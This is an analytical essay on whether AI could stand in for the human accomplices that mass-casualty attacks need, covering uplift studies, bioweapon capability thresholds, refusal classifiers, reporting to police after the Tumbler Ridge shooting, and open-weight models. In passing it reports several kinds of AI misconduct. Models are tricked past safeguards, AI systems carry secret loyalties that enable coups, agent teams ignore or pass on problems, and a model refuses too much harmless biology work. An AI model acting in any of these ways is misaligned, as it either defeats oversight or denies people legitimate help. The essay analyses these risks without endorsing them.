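In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagined a history in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. Threats of punishment would not have been enough, because a few people would have used the bomb whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom thought only extremely effective policing could have stopped them, and this might have required constant surveillance of everyone.

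The psychologist Steven Pinker was far more optimistic in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Drawing on the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he argued that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, which gives society more chances to stop them. He considered the lone villain who can destroy the world mostly fictional.

The cases so far fit Pinker's view better. Neither Ted Kaczynski nor Bruce Ivins came close to mass killing on his own, and even Aum, despite its scientists and money, fell far short of its aims. But they can't refute Bostrom, who was asking about a technology that might exist one day. Pinker's argument also depends on teams being made up of people. If software took over more of the work, a weapon could stay just as complicated to make, but the project might involve only one person who could give it away.

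### Ability and motive

Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, argues in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI is about to take the place of accomplices. Mass killing takes both motive and ability, and he thinks the two may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually has none of these. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner a trained virologist's ability.

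The argument holds even if the ability to carry out a catastrophic biological attack and the desire to do so are unrelated. Suppose one person in 100,000 has the ability and one in a million has the desire. Among eight billion people, the expected number with both is 0.08, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave the ability to one person in 100, the expected number would be 80. These figures are invented, and a negative correlation would make the first result even smaller, but most of the danger comes from giving more people the ability.

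It is also hard to tell whether the correlation exists. Kaczynski, Ivins and Tsuchiya all had advanced scientific training, but people without such training are less likely to appear in a record of sophisticated attacks. More recently, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who were using its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one request was for help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. That is weak evidence of murderous intent, since people who apply for grants expect others to read their plans.

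Amodei says the best objection he considers is that a disturbed person might not want to carry out a biological attack, even if AI could help. The attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular people, and would offer little to someone with military fantasies. It might also take months, and most disturbed people may lack the patience. In the example above, if only one in 100 of the 80 people had the patience and chose this method, the expected number would fall from 80 to 0.8.

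Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". He writes that people's motives change and that attackers have already used AI, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Sooner or later someone will probably want to kill as many people as possible, and that has to lead to an attack only once. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks there is a serious risk of a major one over a few years and across millions of people.

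The September 11 example supports his argument less than it seems to. Those hijackers had an organisation to train them, house them and hold them to their oaths, and several candidates still dropped out. Their patience is little evidence of how patient people would be when working alone with a chatbot. Kaczynski is a better example, because he kept going by himself for 17 years. AI could also shorten the work, so an attacker would need less patience.

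### Novices in a real laboratory

The argument assumes that AI can make an unskilled person capable. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

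Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have helped a little. About 69 percent of those who had it grew cells, compared with 55 percent of those who didn't, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

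So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected far more people to finish, about 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

These results are somewhat more reassuring than Anthropic's own. Amodei writes that its mid-2025 measurements suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's pooled estimate makes a tripling unlikely for a typical laboratory task but leaves a doubling possible. However, the trial and Anthropic may not have measured the same skills.

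The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials without arousing suspicion. They did each task separately and never had to combine them. Even with pay and fixed hours, 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, which somewhat supports the objection about patience.

Participants could not ask a skilled person for help, so the trial compared AI with the internet, not with an accomplice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. A colleague in the lab could also show this, and could notice mistakes as they happened. Aum's biological programme failed partly because it lacked such practical skill.

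### What newer models can do

The models in that trial are now well over a year old. Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and risks, with each new model. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new type of such weapon.

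CB-2 is therefore quite close to a test of whether AI can replace an expert accomplice. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not do this. It had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and it made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic was less sure about CB-1 and chose to treat the model as having reached it. With safeguards in place, the company considered the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible".

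The evidence behind these judgements is mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a practical virology test, where human experts average 0.22. In an exercise, biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and one team of generalists outscored a team of specialists on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

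Those generalists still had doctorates. When Anthropic asked its own science fellows to design a harmful agent with the model's help, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to make confident, optimistic plans and revise them when challenged, and users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of its errors. An attacker without that knowledge might still need to recruit an expert to check the work, and the expert could go to the police.

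Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later the same month, puts that model between the two thresholds as well. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also wants the company to explain what result would have crossed the threshold.

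Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its own products safe to release, so outside checks are useful. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out how much of it came from labour-intensive tests. The September tests also produced plans, designs and answers but required no laboratory work, so they can't show whether novices with a 2026 model would do better than the ones in Boston.

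### Software that refuses

An AI model can also refuse a request, which is its closest equivalent to an accomplice's refusal. Anthropic trains Claude never to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and since mid-2025 it has run a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says the company added this second defence because people can trick any model into misbehaving. The program accounts for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He worries that companies will drop such programs to save money, since they are not required to keep them.

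Refusal can also protect people from their own government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. AI could replace soldiers and officials who might have refused. They also warn that someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty to one person. In 1945, local officials and industrialists protected Germany by obstructing Hitler's destruction order, and obedient machines would have removed that protection.

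Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is meant to preserve this check. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed "many hands" and says Claude should think of itself as one of those hands. It says Claude should refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

But many copies of one model are a poor substitute for many people. Suppose that each of 20 officials independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order. The chance that at least one refuses is 88 percent. If 20 copies of a model with the same 10 percent chance replace them, and all the copies respond identically, the chance is only 10 percent. The copies could also all refuse, which 20 officials would almost never do, so much depends on how well the company trained the model, and a secret loyalty could corrupt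 every copy.

Copies don't always respond identically, though, and working together can make them less careful. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that AI agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks checked less than single agents did, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Toshihiro Ouchi described something similar in Aum, where anyone with qualms assumed that somebody else would speak up. Having the AI agents criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one as safety lead did. None of the tasks involved planning a murder, so the result may not apply to requests that a model would recognise as monstrous.

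The constitution says that an AI could in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no procedures for handling such reports. A person who refuses to join a plot can go straight to the police, but when Claude refuses, somebody at the company has to notice and decide whether to call them.

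### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI staff had reviewed some of her conversations with ChatGPT eight months earlier.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to one lawsuit, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account but did not tell the police. She then opened a second one, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

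OpenAI said her activity had not appeared to show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its standard for calling the police. In March the parents of a badly wounded girl alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing (Fortune, 2026). In September thirty people who had been at the school filed further complaints. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them.

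Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team, Chris Lehane, had been involved in the decision. He also denied that political or public relations concerns had influenced it. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a report.

The conversations could help settle the dispute, but OpenAI would not give them to the provincial government, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

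That is possible, because the police would have had eight months to act. But they would also have needed to take the call seriously, find legal grounds to intervene and do something effective. Earlier referrals did not stop the Southport attacker.

Here a company had received the kind of disclosure that lone attackers often make to friends or relatives. Unlike a spoken remark, her messages left a written record. In June 2025, software picked them out from those of an enormous number of users, but the disclosure still did not reach the police.

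OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, reports that OpenAI told the federal government it would now refer conversations like Van Rootselaar's to the police.

### The case against reporting

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect a company to report these thoughts, some will stop talking, including a few who may have been looking for a way to calm down. OpenAI has argued that an unexpected visit from the police can be distressing. Kwon told CFJC Today that the company tries to balance security and privacy, and that its judgement is "not infallible".

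False alarms are a serious problem because real attackers are rare. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a mass killing. A system that catches 90 percent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 90 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the police would receive 90 correct reports and about 500 false ones. The numbers are invented, but they show why companies need careful human review before they call the police. Reporting may still be worthwhile, since many people would accept 500 needless police visits to prevent even a few massacres.

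Models can also refuse too readily. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent because the model was turning away too much harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it still blocked requests in riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic offers its newest model in two versions. Everyone can use the one with strong safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for the other, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

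Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving such decisions to the companies. He told Bond that the only people examining safety systems are those who make money from them, and he wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Canada's government has discussed with OpenAI having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. That would take the decision away from a company worried about its reputation, but more strangers would read private conversations.

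A monitored chatbot could be a riskier accomplice than a human one. Suppose a person working alone has a 5 percent chance each year of giving the plan away, and the company running the chatbot has a separate 20 percent chance each year of noticing the plan and getting the police to stop it. The plan would have a 44 percent chance of surviving three years, about the same as for a group of five people without AI. The 20 percent is a guess, and the chance would be close to zero for a company that never called the police.

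### Models that nobody monitors

It would also be close to zero for a model running on the attacker's own computer. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose maker has published the numbers that determine how it behaves. The maker can't see the conversations, close an account or call the police, and it can't withdraw the model once people have copies. In the same example, the chance of lasting three years would return to 86 percent.

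Downloadable models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure measures help with biological weapons, where the gap may differ.

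The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many users have to rent it, which leaves a record of payment. But that record wouldn't show that someone was planning a murder, and cheaper hardware will make renting less necessary. If open-weight models stay a few months behind closed ones, a closed model that could replace an expert accomplice would soon have a downloadable equal. Governments and companies would have only those months to prepare other defences. Amodei supports mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and recommends early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccine development and better protective equipment. These measures would work even if nobody had seen the attacker's conversations with the model.
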